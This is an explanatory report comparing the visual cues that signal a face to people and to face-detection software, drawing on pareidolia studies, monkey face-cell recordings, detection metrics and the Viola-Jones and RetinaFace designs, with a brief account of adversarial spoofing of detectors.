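# Signifier misalignment: which visual cues indicate a face to people and to computer vision systems

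## What it means for an image to signal a face

People and software do not always agree on whether a picture contains a face. People readily see a face in an electrical outlet, whose two slots sit above a round hole like two eyes above an open mouth, while knowing that nobody is there. Face-detection programs usually detect nothing in such a picture. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, ran one of these programs, RetinaFace, on 4,522 regions where people had marked a face in photographs of everyday objects and scenes. It detected a face in 51 of them, or 1.1 percent.

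Signifier misalignment is this kind of disagreement, in which a pattern signals a face to one observer but not to another. The outlet example alone does not show why it happens. The software may rely on different visual properties than people do, or it may rely on much the same properties but require more of them.

### Signifiers, cues and faciality

A signifier is a visible pattern that an observer, human or machine, takes as a sign that a face is present. The term comes from semiotics, the study of signs. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure divided a sign into its observable form (the signifier) and the idea that form stands for (the signified). Applying the term to software is open to objection, since Schiller (2025) argues in *The Janusian Face of Facial Recognition, Part 1* that interpreting signs is something people do and that the computer's share of the work is only "signal determination".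 We can still compare when people and programs detect faces without settling this question, because for a program, "takes as a sign" means only that the pattern leads it to return a face.

A cue is a measurable property of an image, such as dark eyes above lighter cheeks, that makes an observer more likely to report a face. An electrical outlet has at least two cues: a pair of dark marks side by side, and another mark centred below them. Together the marks form a face-like arrangement, meaning the spatial layout of a face in any material. An observer's threshold is the amount of evidence the observer needs before reporting a face.

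Faciality is the property of counting as a face for a given observer. An electrical outlet has faciality for a person who sees a face in it, but not for a program that detects no face there. The French theorists Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari use the word for a social system that produces faces and gives them meaning. *Facing Identity* (Santo, 2024) applies their idea to what people believe a face reveals about race, gender and sexuality. This report uses the word only in its perceptual sense.

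Face detection means deciding whether an image contains a face and, if so, where. A detector is software that does this. Face recognition means deciding whose face it is. A phone that unlocks for its owner does both. Recognition programs typically run a detector first, then work on whatever it returns. McCoyd and Wagner (2016) point out in *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* that anyone who wants to fool recognition therefore has to fool detection first.

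### The four combinations of verdicts

With one human verdict and one machine verdict for each region of an image, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Detector reports a face | Detector reports no face |
|---|---|---|
| **People report a face** | Agreement on a face: a clear frontal photograph of a person | Human-only face: an electrical outlet with eye-like slots |
| **People report no face** | Machine-only face: a picture that looks like plain granite but that someone has adjusted until a detector accepts it | Agreement on no face: a patch of background beside the object |

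McCoyd and Wagner made the granite picture using Viola-Jones, an older detector that compares the average brightness of neighbouring rectangles. They started with an ordinary photograph of a face. Their program repeatedly picked a random pixel, moved its brightness halfway towards that of the matching pixel in an image of granite, and undid the change if Viola-Jones stopped reporting a face. After many rounds, Viola-Jones still detected a face, but the image no longer stood out as one to McCoyd and Wagner. Using sand or plain white instead of granite gave similar results.

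To make the background patches, Chen and colleagues cut one square from each of 400 of their photographs, well away from any marked face. RetinaFace detected a face in one of the 400 squares and in one of the 400 face-like regions from the same photographs. These counts are too small to show a difference between the two.

Whether a real face is present is a separate fact, and the table leaves it out. Another of McCoyd and Wagner's tests shows why it needs separate treatment. They mixed a photograph of a person's face with a cover picture, giving every pixel the value

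mixed pixel = r × cover pixel + (1 − r) × face pixel

where r runs from 0 (all face) to 1 (all cover). With granite as the cover, Viola-Jones reported a face up to r = 0.16, while the authors could still make one out up to r = 0.58. For sand the two limits were 0.08 and 0.74, and for plain grey 0.45 and 0.95. A mixture between the limits is a human-only face, just as the outlet is. But the mixture began as a photograph of somebody, and the detector has missed a real face. With the outlet there was never anybody to find. A man in heavy face paint and a cloud with two dark hollows could share that cell of the table for the same reason.

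So the table records agreement, not accuracy. To call a verdict an error, one also has to say what the observer was supposed to find. A detector meant for human faces is correct when it returns nothing for an outlet. Portraits and cartoons depict a face without a person being there, so whoever labels the images needs a rule for them. *Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) introduced the picture collection that Chen and colleagues later used. The collection excludes every image that contained the face of an actual human or animal, but its annotations class only 47 percent of the remaining faces as accidental rather than designed.

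### How researchers measure the human verdict

The most direct method is to show someone an image and ask whether it contains a face. McCoyd and Wagner did a version of this on themselves. They replaced a random share of a face's pixels with pixels from a cover picture. Starting from images with no face pixels left, they looked at five images at each level and noted when a face first became recognisable. Both observers already knew that a face was hidden in the picture, which probably helped them see it with fewer face pixels than a stranger would need. This would widen the range of mixtures in which only people see a face. Their knowledge strengthens the result for pictures in which only the machine finds a face, because a stranger is unlikely to notice a face that people who know where it was still miss. However, McCoyd and Wagner also had an interest in their attack succeeding.

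Measuring how quickly people detect a face gives a graded result rather than a yes or no. In some experiments, people search for a face among other objects, and they should find a pattern sooner if it signals a face strongly. Other experiments measure how long an image takes to reach awareness. Chen and colleagues cite one by Caruana and Seymour, in which face-like objects reached awareness faster than matched objects that did not resemble faces.

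Counting faces is a suitable measure for images that might contain several faces or none. Hamilton and colleagues showed people patches of random visual noise and asked how many faces they saw in each, from zero to nine. They also checked response times to make sure that low counts did not come from people giving up. They then ran detectors on noise images and counted every box returned with a confidence above 10 percent, so the human and machine results were in the same unit.

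A face detector reports where each face is, so comparing it with people on photographs also requires someone to draw a box around each face that people see. Hamilton and colleagues found candidate pictures by searching a very large web collection for phrases such as "accidental faces", then marked about five thousand of them by hand. The search favours pictures in which somebody had already noticed a face, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often people see faces in objects generally. In their acknowledgements, they also thank one annotator for hundreds of hours of work, so the human labels may depend heavily on the judgement of a few people.

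### How researchers measure the detector's verdict

A detector usually returns a list of boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1 that rises with the evidence for a face inside the box. Whoever runs the detector sets a threshold and discards the boxes that score below it. A box with a score of 0.4 therefore counts as a face at a threshold of 0.3 but is discarded at 0.5. Changing the threshold can move an image from one cell of the table to another, even though the image and the program stay the same.

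To decide whether a box has found the face that people marked, researchers compute an overlap score, known in the field as intersection over union:

overlap score = area that both boxes share ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

Suppose the marked box is 100 by 100 pixels and the detector returns a box of the same size, 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the score is 8,000 ÷ 12,000, or about 0.67. If the error grows to 40 pixels, the shared area falls to 6,000, the total rises to 14,000, and the score drops to 0.43. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) gives 0.5 as the typical pass mark, so the detector is credited with finding the face when the error is 20 pixels but is charged with a false alarm when it is 40.

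Precision and recall summarise a detector's results over a set of images. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the marked faces that it found. Lowering the confidence threshold never reduces recall, but it often reduces precision, because boxes with lower confidence are more often wrong. Average precision combines the two measures across all thresholds. In one hypothetical set of images with four marked faces, a detector returns five boxes, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. The boxes at 0.70 and 0.30 are wrong, and the detector misses one face. With all five boxes counted, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4.

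| Lowest confidence kept | Boxes kept | Correct boxes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each newly found face adds 0.25 to recall, so each contributes 0.25 times the precision at that point: 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, which makes 0.69. The unfound face contributes nothing. Had the two wrong boxes carried the highest confidences, the same five boxes would have scored only 0.36. (Evaluation programs differ a little in how they smooth the curve.)

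The calculation already covers every threshold, so choosing a lower one does not improve the score. *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) notes that neither precision nor recall counts true negatives, so a detector gets no direct credit for correctly returning nothing on patches of wall and sky.

On the collection of face-like objects, Hamilton and colleagues measured an average precision of 7.9 percent for one version of RetinaFace. That figure and the 1.1 percent from Chen and colleagues measure different things. Chen and colleagues gave the detector an image already cropped around the face and counted any detection, wherever the box fell in the crop. Hamilton and colleagues used whole pictures, required the box to be in the right place, and took the ranking of boxes into account. By both measures, RetinaFace was far from matching the human annotators.

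### Neural networks and adversarial examples

RetinaFace is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The network passes the colour values of an image's pixels through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a simple rule to the sums, such as replacing negative ones with zero. In a detector, the final layers produce the boxes and their confidence scores.

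A training program sets the network's weights automatically, using a training set of images in which people have marked the right answers. It runs the network on these images, measures how far the output is from the marks, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many times. Many face detectors are trained on WIDER FACE, a collection of 32,203 images with 393,703 marked faces. Forty percent of the collection is set aside for training and half for testing, since a network can do well on images it has trained on and still fail on new ones. The procedure doesn't favour the cues that people use, so the network may come to rely on any property that separates faces from everything else in the training set.

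Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on new images, usually a smaller and more specialised set. Hamilton and colleagues took the version of RetinaFace that had scored 7.9 percent and trained it for ten more rounds. About 90 percent of the images were of their face-like objects, and the rest came from WIDER FACE so that the network would keep its ability to detect human faces. Its average precision on face-like objects rose to 33.9 percent. As a control, they trained the same network further on human faces alone, which raised its score only to 9.8 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new images rather than the extra training itself.

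An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or constructed so that a model gives a wrong output. An attacker with access to a network's weights can calculate, for each pixel, whether brightening it slightly would raise or lower the confidence score. The attacker then changes every pixel a little in whichever direction moves the score as intended, and repeats the process. If each of 10,000 pixels moves the network's internal score by only 0.001, together they move it by 10, though a person may not notice any change in the picture. This method can push a real face below the detection threshold or a meaningless pattern above it. An adversarial patch confines the alteration to one small image, which the attacker can print and place in a scene.

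Viola-Jones is poorly suited to this calculation because it returns only a yes or a no, without indicating how close an image came to the other answer. McCoyd and Wagner therefore had to proceed by trial and error, one pixel at a time.

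## The cues that signal a face to people

Researchers can't read the settings of a person's visual system as an attacker can read a neural network's weights. To find the cues that people use, they change one property of a picture, such as its brightness or orientation, and measure whether people become slower or less accurate. Detecting a face depends on the features that all faces share, as Tsao and Livingstone point out in *Mechanisms of Face Perception* (2008), while telling people apart depends on how faces differ. An experiment in which people name faces can therefore miss a cue that matters for detection, or identify one that doesn't.

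### The order of light and dark

In most photographs of a face, the eye regions are darker than the forehead and cheeks. How much darker depends on the lighting, the camera and the skin, but the order rarely changes. The vision scientist Pawan Sinha built this regularity into a "ratio template", which lists pairs of face regions and records which region of each pair should be darker. An image matches the template if enough of its pairs have the right order. The exact brightness of each region matters little, as these hypothetical grey values show (0 is black and 255 is white):

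| Picture | Eye region | Cheek | Forehead | Are the eyes darker than both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 90 | 160 | 180 | Yes |
| Same face in half the light | 45 | 80 | 90 | Yes |
| Negative of the first photograph | 165 | 95 | 75 | No |

The direction of such a difference, dark on light or light on dark, is called contrast polarity. A photographic negative reverses it everywhere but keeps all the outlines and distances between features. Gilad, Meng and Sinha (2009), in *Role of ordinal contrast relationships in face encoding*, compared the regions in 50 randomly chosen face images, including some of people with dark or oily skin. The eye region was darker than the cheeks and forehead in all of them. Lighting a face from below is one of the few ways to change this order.

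They then tested whether people depend on it. From 24 grey photographs of celebrities, they made full negatives, negatives with only the eye region turned back to positive, and versions with only the positive eyes on a blank silhouette of the head. Fifteen people, five for each version, tried to name the celebrities. Of the celebrities they could name from the ordinary photographs, the participants named 54 percent from the full negatives, 13 percent from the eyes alone, and 92 percent from the negatives with positive eyes. If the negative face and the eyes had offered two independent chances to recognise someone, the participants would have named about 60 percent from the combination (1 − 0.46 × 0.87).

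The eye region seems special in this respect. When Gilad and colleagues turned the mouth back to positive instead, nine other people improved only from 67 to 71 percent, a difference that could be chance. *Contrast negation and the importance of the eye region for holistic representations* (2013) also reports no significant benefit from restoring the forehead, nose or mouth. Brain scans show a similar pattern. The fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, responds more to faces than to other objects. In an experiment by Yue, Nasr and colleagues (2013), it responded 26 percent less to contrast-reversed faces. When Gilad and colleagues scanned eight people, restoring the eye region brought the response on the right side of the brain back to about the level for ordinary photographs.

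However, the people in the naming experiments already knew they were looking at faces. A negative of a portrait makes the sitter hard to name, but it still plainly shows a face. To test whether contrast polarity also matters for detection, researchers need pictures in which people may or may not see a face.

### The "totem pole" study

Paras and Webster (2013), in *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception*, used pictures that contained no faces. They gave each pixel a random grey value, mirrored the left half onto the right, and filtered the result so that coarse patterns had more contrast than fine ones, as in natural scenes. The images resembled textured inkblots. People saw many faces in them, stacked along the vertical midline, but saw only a few indistinct ones when the images weren't mirrored.

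Eight observers searched these images for as long as they liked and marked more than 1,000 faces. For each face, they chose its apparent species, age, gender and expression from menus, marked the features they could see, and drew over them. Paras and Webster could then measure the brightness and position of whatever an observer had taken for an eye or a mouth.

Observers marked eyes in 95 percent of the faces on average, compared with 69 percent for a nose, 65 percent for a mouth and 13 percent for ears. One observer marked eyes in 99 percent of faces but a nose in only 26 percent and a mouth in 30 percent. The regions marked as eyes were usually darker than their surroundings, whereas noses and mouths could be either darker or lighter.

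The mirroring may have inflated the figure for eyes, because it matches every dark spot on the left with one on the right, creating many possible pairs of eyes. Paras and Webster therefore made a second set of images in which they reversed light and dark on one side, so that every dark spot was matched with a bright one. If observers had relied mainly on symmetry, they would have kept seeing faces along the midline, with one dark eye and one bright one. Instead, four new observers reported faces all over the image, again with dark regions as the eyes. Contrast polarity therefore outweighed symmetry in a task that required observers to find a face rather than name one.

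The size of the eyes that observers marked rose closely with the distance between them, and observers rarely chose small dark spots far from the midline. Paras and Webster conclude that the cue has three parts, two dark spots and a mostly empty gap between them, with a fairly fixed ratio of spot size to spacing. This ratio is useful because it stays the same when a face moves further away, as the eyes and the gap shrink together. The gap may matter partly because of the noise in the images, since two small spots far apart will usually have other marks between them that suggest a different face.

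Other proportions varied widely. The distance between the eyes was on average five times the vertical distance from the eyes to the nose, far more than in a human face. Observers described only 21 percent of the faces as human, which may help explain the difference. They described 44 percent as other mammals and 16 percent as monsters. The experiment therefore measured how readily people see faces of any kind, whereas developers train most detectors to find human faces.

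Observers saw an expression in 64 percent of the faces and an approximate age in nearly all. Paras and Webster think this happens because a few simple marks are enough to make a region look like a face, and people then interpret the rest of the noise to fit, so that random lines become brows, cheekbones or wrinkles. If they are right, observers saw some of the noses and mouths they marked only because they had already seen a face. This doubt applies less to the eyes, because observers needed them in almost every case and consistently chose dark regions for them.

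Paras and Webster also tested whether two dark spots trigger the other responses that real faces do. They blurred the noise to remove small features, added a pair of dark blobs, and found that people rated the result as more face-like when the blobs lay side by side in a symmetric image. But seven people remembered these images no better than less face-like ones. Four others did not show the usual gaze pattern for faces, which is to spend more time looking below the eyes than above them. In three people, scalp electrodes recorded the N170, a brain response about 170 milliseconds after a picture appears that is typically larger for faces. Real faces produced a strong N170, but the response to noise with "eyes" was no larger than the response to noise without them. These groups are very small, and the blurred images were much less convincing than the original noise. Still, the results fit Paras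 and Webster's suggestion that different stages of face processing have different thresholds, so an image can trigger one stage without triggering the next.

### Upright layout, outline and colour

Nearly all the faces people reported in the noise were upright, with the eyes above the nose and mouth. When Paras and Webster turned an image upside down, people saw different faces in it, again upright. This advantage of upright faces over upside-down ones is called the inversion effect. Noise may exaggerate it, because an upright face is always available nearby to compete with an inverted one.

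Photographs of real faces provide a cleaner test. In *Own-race and own-age biases facilitate visual awareness of faces under interocular suppression* (Stein, End and Sterzer, 2014), 14 participants were shown a face in one eye and flashing coloured patterns in the other, which can keep the face out of awareness for several seconds. As soon as any part of the face became visible, they pressed a key to indicate whether it was on the left or the right, without having to recognise anyone. Upright faces of young white adults became visible about 0.9 seconds sooner than the same photographs upside down. Turning a photograph upside down doesn't change its colours, contrasts or outlines, so the difference must come from the layout or from people's experience of upright faces.

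The basic layout of a face is enough to produce some of this advantage. In an earlier experiment that Stein and colleagues describe, head-shaped patterns containing three dark blobs also became visible sooner when the blobs were arranged like two eyes above a mouth. The inversion effect was smaller for these patterns than for photographs, which suggests that real faces offer further cues. The 2014 experiment supports this, because the advantage of upright faces was about 0.4 seconds for young Black adults and for older white adults, roughly half or less of the advantage for young white adults. All these faces have the same basic layout but differ in shape and in how the skin reflects light, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

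Stein and colleagues attribute the difference to experience, since all the participants were white and aged between 20 and 35. If they are right, Black or older observers should show the opposite pattern, but they did not test either group. A difference in brightness or contrast is unlikely to be the explanation, because the groups of faces took about equally long to become visible when upside down.

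The outline of the head also helps, though people can see a face without it. Paras and Webster cite an experiment by Rieth and colleagues in which people looked for faces in noise that contained none. When the researchers drew an oval around the noise, people's reports followed a simple arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth. Without the oval, dark regions still triggered the reports, but in a less definite arrangement. Paras and Webster suspect that a face in profile depends more on its outline than a frontal one does, which would explain why their observers hardly ever saw profiles.

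Brightness clearly matters more than colour for finding the layout of a face. Nine of Paras and Webster's observers looked at noise in which either the brightness or the colour was symmetric while the other was random. They reported faces along the midline when brightness was symmetric, but when only colour was symmetric, the faces they reported were no longer aligned with it. This is weak evidence about skin colour, though, which might help people pick out a likely region before they have found any eyes.

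Experiments with photographs give some support to this supplementary role for colour. In *Isolated face features are sufficient to elicit ultra-rapid and involuntary orienting responses*, Kauffmann, Khazaz and colleagues (2021) asked 16 people to look as quickly as possible at whichever of two pictures contained a face. Removing the colour did not slow them down. But when the pictures were cut into 16 pieces and shuffled, people looked at the wrong one in 29 percent of grey trials and 19 percent of coloured ones. Colour made an even bigger difference when the target was a flower (41 percent errors in grey, 23 percent in colour), so it may simply help people find anything whose shape has been broken up. People can see a face without skin colour. *Faces in Places* (2011) separately averaged 50 real faces and 50 patterns that only looked like faces. Both averages suggested eyes, a nose, a mouth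 and an outline, but only the real faces had a distinctive colour, which was pinkish.

### Parts or the whole arrangement

Psychologists disagree about whether people detect a face by its separate parts or by their arrangement. Inverted faces have the same parts as upright ones, so the inversion effect supports the second view. Kauffmann and colleagues tested this question with eye movements, the fastest responses that people make.

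In each trial, a picture of a face and a picture of a vehicle appeared on opposite sides of the screen for 0.4 seconds. Participants had to look at the face picture in one session and the vehicle picture in another. One group of 24 people saw the pictures upright and upside down. Another 23 saw them cut into 2, 9 or 16 pieces and shuffled. The researchers recorded the share of eye movements that went to the wrong picture and the earliest time at which correct movements reliably outnumbered wrong ones.

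| Face picture | Earliest reliable eye movement | Eye movements to the wrong picture |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 130 ms | 9.4% |
| Upside down | 130 ms | 12.4% |
| Shuffled, 2 pieces | 120 ms | 14.5% |
| Shuffled, 9 pieces | 130 ms | 13.9% |
| Shuffled, 16 pieces | 120 ms | 15.2% |

The earliest eye movements toward faces were about equally fast however the researchers changed the arrangement. When vehicles were the target, the earliest eye movements never took less than 150 milliseconds. People asked to look at the vehicle looked at the face instead in 23 percent of trials with upright pictures and 21 percent with inverted ones. Shuffling the pictures did not make this mistake less common, and with 16 pieces it happened in 32 percent of trials. These results are hard to explain if people must put the whole face together before responding to it.

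But the arrangement did affect accuracy. People made more mistakes with inverted faces than with upright ones, but only in eye movements that took about 160 milliseconds or longer. In the third experiment, shuffling also slowed the average movement towards a face from 159 to 177 milliseconds. Kauffmann and colleagues propose that isolated parts are enough to attract the eyes quickly, while people use the whole arrangement as a template when they search for a face and need to be accurate.

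Kauffmann and colleagues could not identify which parts of a face attract people's eyes. With whole faces, people's eyes landed close to the eyes in the picture, even when it was upside down. With shuffled faces, they landed further away, often on whichever pieces were nearest the centre of the screen. Looking towards a face also requires less evidence than reporting one. Participants knew that one of the two pictures contained a face and that the other was, for example, a truck, so a patch of cheek or hair could be enough to tell them apart. They note that in an earlier search experiment with up to 65 distracting pictures, shuffling severely impaired people's ability to find a face.

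The arrangement matters much more when the parts do not look like parts of a face. People can recognise an eye cut out of a photograph, but they would not take a single slot of an electrical outlet for an eye. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024), Sharma, Vinken and colleagues cut pictures of face-like objects into quarters and shuffled them, which made it much harder for people to see a face. The faces in Paras and Webster's noise likewise depended on pairs of spots in the right place. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about different pictures, because real faces contain parts that are evidence by themselves, while most of the evidence in objects and noise has to come from how the parts are arranged.

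### Face cells in monkeys

Face cells are neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, an area in the temporal lobe that processes complex shapes, that fire much more for faces than for other objects. Researchers can record from these cells to look for the cues that signal a face without asking anyone whether they see one.

Face-selective cells respond to contrast polarity, meaning which of two regions is brighter. In *What Makes a Cell Face Selective?*, Ohayon, Freiwald and Tsao (2012) showed macaques a face-like collage and varied the brightness of each region at random, while keeping the shapes and positions the same. In half the cells, the response ranged from none to stronger than the response to a real face, depending on the combination of light and dark. The response depended mostly on the direction of the differences, such as whether the nose was brighter than the left eye. Different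 cells preferred the same directions, which matched the contrasts that some face-detection programs use.

Most of the cells in that experiment also responded to the geometry of the features. *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe* (Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone, 2009) found that cells in one face-selective area detected particular combinations of face parts, and that their firing typically rose or fell steadily as a feature changed in size or position. The paper describes the cells' strategy as both part-based and holistic, so these recordings do not settle the dispute over parts and wholes either.

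*Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (Bardon, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether whatever makes a face cell fire also looks like a face, by searching for the images that each cell responded to most. A neural network generated pictures, the researchers showed them to a monkey while recording from the cell, and a search program used the responses to produce the next set. Over many rounds, the pictures drove the cell more and more strongly. The main analysis included 39 pictures obtained this way from face cells, defined as cells that fired more than three times as much for faces as for objects.

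The pictures excited the cells as strongly as real faces did, and sometimes more. One cell fired 26 times a second above its resting rate for human faces, and 64 times for the pictures tailored to it. Yet people asked to describe the 39 pictures in one word answered "monkey" 14 percent of the time and "face" only 4 percent. The network's painterly style does not explain this, because people answered "face", "man" or "woman" 63 percent of the time for ordinary photographs of faces converted into the same style.

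The pictures did have something to do with faces. For 47 similar pictures made with cells that did not prefer faces, people answered "monkey" only 3 percent of the time and "face" 2 percent. The cells belonged to monkeys but the judges were human, so the monkeys may have seen faces in some of these pictures.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar gap with photographs of objects. In eight macaques, face cells fired more for objects in which people see a face than for similar objects without one. But how face-like each object looked to people explained only about 0 to 2 percent of the variation in a typical face cell's response. The cells still preferred the face-like objects when the quarters of each picture were shuffled, which spoils the face for people. They responded mainly to the quarters containing the "eyes", even when the monkeys saw those quarters alone, as just pieces of an object.

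A feature that activates a face cell may not make a person see a face, because researchers identify face cells by comparing responses to faces with responses to a limited set of other objects. A cell that responds to dark round spots on a lighter background will be classed as a face cell, since faces contain such spots and most of the other objects do not, but it will also fire for a button or a knob. More generally, *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) notes that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no meaning in common. For example, a single neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Whether a person reports seeing a face presumably depends on many cells, so an image that strongly activates one of them may still lack other cues the person needs to see a face.

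If so, combining the cells should predict people's judgements better than any one cell does. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a weighted sum of the responses at all their recording sites. In the central part of the inferotemporal cortex, the sum accounted for 2.5 percent of the variation in people's ratings, out of the 61 percent that the reliability of the data allowed. In the front part, it accounted for 6.7 percent out of a possible 78 percent. The front part is a later stage of processing, so its higher figure might mean that the brain combines the evidence gradually. But a weighted sum can miss information that depends on particular combinations of cells, and nobody knows how face-like the objects looked to the monkeys.

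## The cues that signal a face to a detector

Researchers can find the main cues the Viola-Jones detector uses by reading its program, which consists of simple brightness comparisons at known places in the image. Newer detectors are neural networks. Reading their weights reveals very little about what makes them report a face, so researchers study them much as they study people.

### Brightness comparisons in Viola-Jones

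*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a detector that tests one small square window of a grey image at a time, repeating the tests with the window at many positions and sizes. Each test uses a "rectangle feature", a difference in brightness between neighbouring rectangles. The simplest kind subtracts the sum of the pixel values in one rectangle from the sum in an adjacent rectangle of the same size. Other kinds compare a central rectangle with the two beside it, or one diagonal pair of rectangles with another. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004), a longer account of the same detector, gives a total of about 160,000 possible features for a window of 24 by 24 pixels.

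Suppose that one feature compares a band across the eyes with an equal band across the cheeks, and that a window passes if the cheeks are brighter by at least 35. These brightness values are invented:

| Picture | Eye band | Cheeks | Cheeks minus eyes | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 80 | 140 | 60 | Yes |
| Dark paint on the cheeks | 80 | 75 | −5 | No |
| Ordinary face in half the light | 40 | 70 | 30 | Not without a correction |

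The painted face fails the detector's test, but a person would still see a face because the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the head are all there.

The face in half the light fails because it is dimmer, and Viola and Jones correct for that. Their program divides each feature's value by the standard deviation of the window, which measures how much the brightness varies within it. Halving the light halves both numbers, so the result stays the same. The correction makes the feature behave more like Sinha's ratio template. It doesn't help with the painted face, because the paint has reversed the order of light and dark.

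To add up rectangles quickly, the program first builds a table known as the integral image. The entry for each pixel is the sum of all the pixel values above it and to its left, including its own row and column. The sum inside any rectangle then takes four entries:

sum = bottom right + top left − top right − bottom left

Here "bottom right" is the rectangle's last pixel, and the other three entries come from just outside its corners. Suppose an eye band 16 pixels wide and 4 high has entries of 24,520 at the bottom right, 3,000 at the top left, 17,400 at the top right and 5,000 at the bottom left. The band's pixels sum to 24,520 + 3,000 − 17,400 − 5,000 = 5,120. Dividing by its 64 pixels gives the average of 80 in the table above. The two subtractions remove everything above the band and everything to its left. They remove the top-left corner region twice, so the program adds it back once.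 A large rectangle takes as many steps as a small one, so the detector can look for large faces by enlarging its rectangles instead of shrinking the picture.

### How training chose the features

Viola and Jones did not decide in advance that dark eyes should matter. They collected 4,916 faces from the web, along with windows that contained no face, and used a training procedure called AdaBoost to select features. This is an example of boosting, which combines many weak tests into a stronger one:

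1. Every training window starts with a weight, which sets how much an error on it counts.
2. The program tries each feature with each useful threshold and keeps the combination with the lowest weighted error.
3. It reduces the weights of the windows that this feature classified correctly, so that the next feature has to do well on the others.
4. It repeats the search until it has enough features.

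Each chosen feature then gets a vote of ln((1 − e) / e), where e is its weighted error. A feature with an error of 0.2 has a vote of 1.39, and one with an error of 0.4 has a vote of 0.41. A window passes if the features that classify it as a face have at least half of the total vote, though Viola and Jones later adjust this threshold.

The first feature that AdaBoost selected for the Viola-Jones detector measures whether the eye region is darker than the upper cheeks. The second measures whether the eyes are darker than the bridge of the nose. People also depend on these contrasts, but AdaBoost selected them without any information about human vision. This suggests that people and the detector share these cues because they are reliable properties of photographed faces.

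Only the early features are this easy to interpret. They had error rates between 0.1 and 0.3, whereas features from later rounds had error rates between 0.4 and 0.5, little better than guessing. Anyone can inspect all 6,060 features in the finished detector, but most don't correspond to a part of the face that a person would name.

### The cascade

A version with 200 features detected 95 percent of faces and raised a false alarm on one window in 14,084. Since a photograph can contain hundreds of thousands of windows, Viola and Jones wanted a false-alarm rate closer to one in a million. They arranged the features into a series of stages, which they call a cascade. Each stage is a separate boosted vote, and the program discards a window as soon as it fails a stage.

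If ten stages each pass 99 percent of the faces and 30 percent of the non-faces that reach them, the whole cascade passes

faces: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, or 90 percent

non-faces: 0.30¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006, or 0.0006 percent

Viola and Jones's detector scanned about 75 million windows in 130 test photographs, or about 578,000 per photograph. At a false alarm rate of 0.0006 percent, the ten stages would still leave three or four false alarms in each photograph. The finished detector has 38 stages. It found 91.4 percent of the 507 faces with 50 false alarms in total, and with a stricter threshold it found 76.1 percent with 10.

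The first stage contains only the two eye features and rejects about half of all non-faces. Most windows fail within the first two stages, so the program calculates an average of only eight features per window. To train each later stage, Viola and Jones used non-faces that the earlier stages had wrongly passed, so those stages learned to separate faces from non-faces with some of the same contrasts.

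In the cascade, strong evidence from one feature can make up for weak evidence from another only within the same stage, because the program discards any window that fails a stage. If a face's eye region fails the first stage, the detector misses the face, however clear the mouth is. Viola and Jones noticed that covering the eyes usually makes the detector fail, but covering the mouth usually doesn't. The detector also becomes unreliable when a face tilts sideways by more than about 15 degrees or turns more than about 45 degrees towards profile, and it sometimes misses faces that are dark against a bright background. Viola and Jones describe the angles as informal observations and give no counts for any of these failures.

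### RetinaFace and its training set

McCoyd and Wagner still described Viola-Jones as the industry standard in 2016, but it performed poorly on difficult photographs. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2015) tested it and three other detectors on the hardest part of their new collection, WIDER FACE, and none reached an average precision of 30 percent. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2019) reported 91.4 percent for their neural network, RetinaFace. The comparison somewhat favors RetinaFace because it was trained on WIDER FACE, whereas the older detectors had been trained on other images.

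The labels in WIDER FACE determine what RetinaFace learns to detect. Yang and colleagues used search engines to find pictures of 60 kinds of event, such as parades, and removed those without a human face. One annotator drew a tight box around the forehead, chin and cheeks of every recognisable face, and two others checked each box. When something covered part of a face, the annotator estimated where the rest was and included it in the box. Half of the faces are only 10 to 50 pixels high. A handbag in one of these pictures that looked like a face would presumably have no box, so training would treat it as background.

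RetinaFace starts from a fixed set of candidate boxes, known as anchors. For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, it lays five grids over the picture, from 160 by 160 positions down to 10 by 10, and places three square boxes of different sizes at every position. This makes 102,300 candidates, from 16 to 406 pixels wide. For each candidate, the network calculates four things:

- a face score, which becomes the confidence of the detection
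- a correction to the position and size of the box
- the positions of five landmarks, namely the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth
- an estimate of the face's three-dimensional shape.

During training, a candidate counts as a face if its overlap score with a marked face is above 0.5, and as background if the score is below 0.3. The program ignores candidates in between. In the earlier example of two 100-pixel boxes, a shift of 20 pixels gives a face and a shift of 40 pixels gives a candidate that the program ignores. More than 99 percent of candidates are background, so the program concentrates on those with the largest errors. This resembles the way Viola and Jones trained their later stages on false alarms. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce a combined error:

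error = face-score error + 0.25 × box error + 0.1 × landmark error + 0.01 × shape error

For background candidates, only the face-score error counts.

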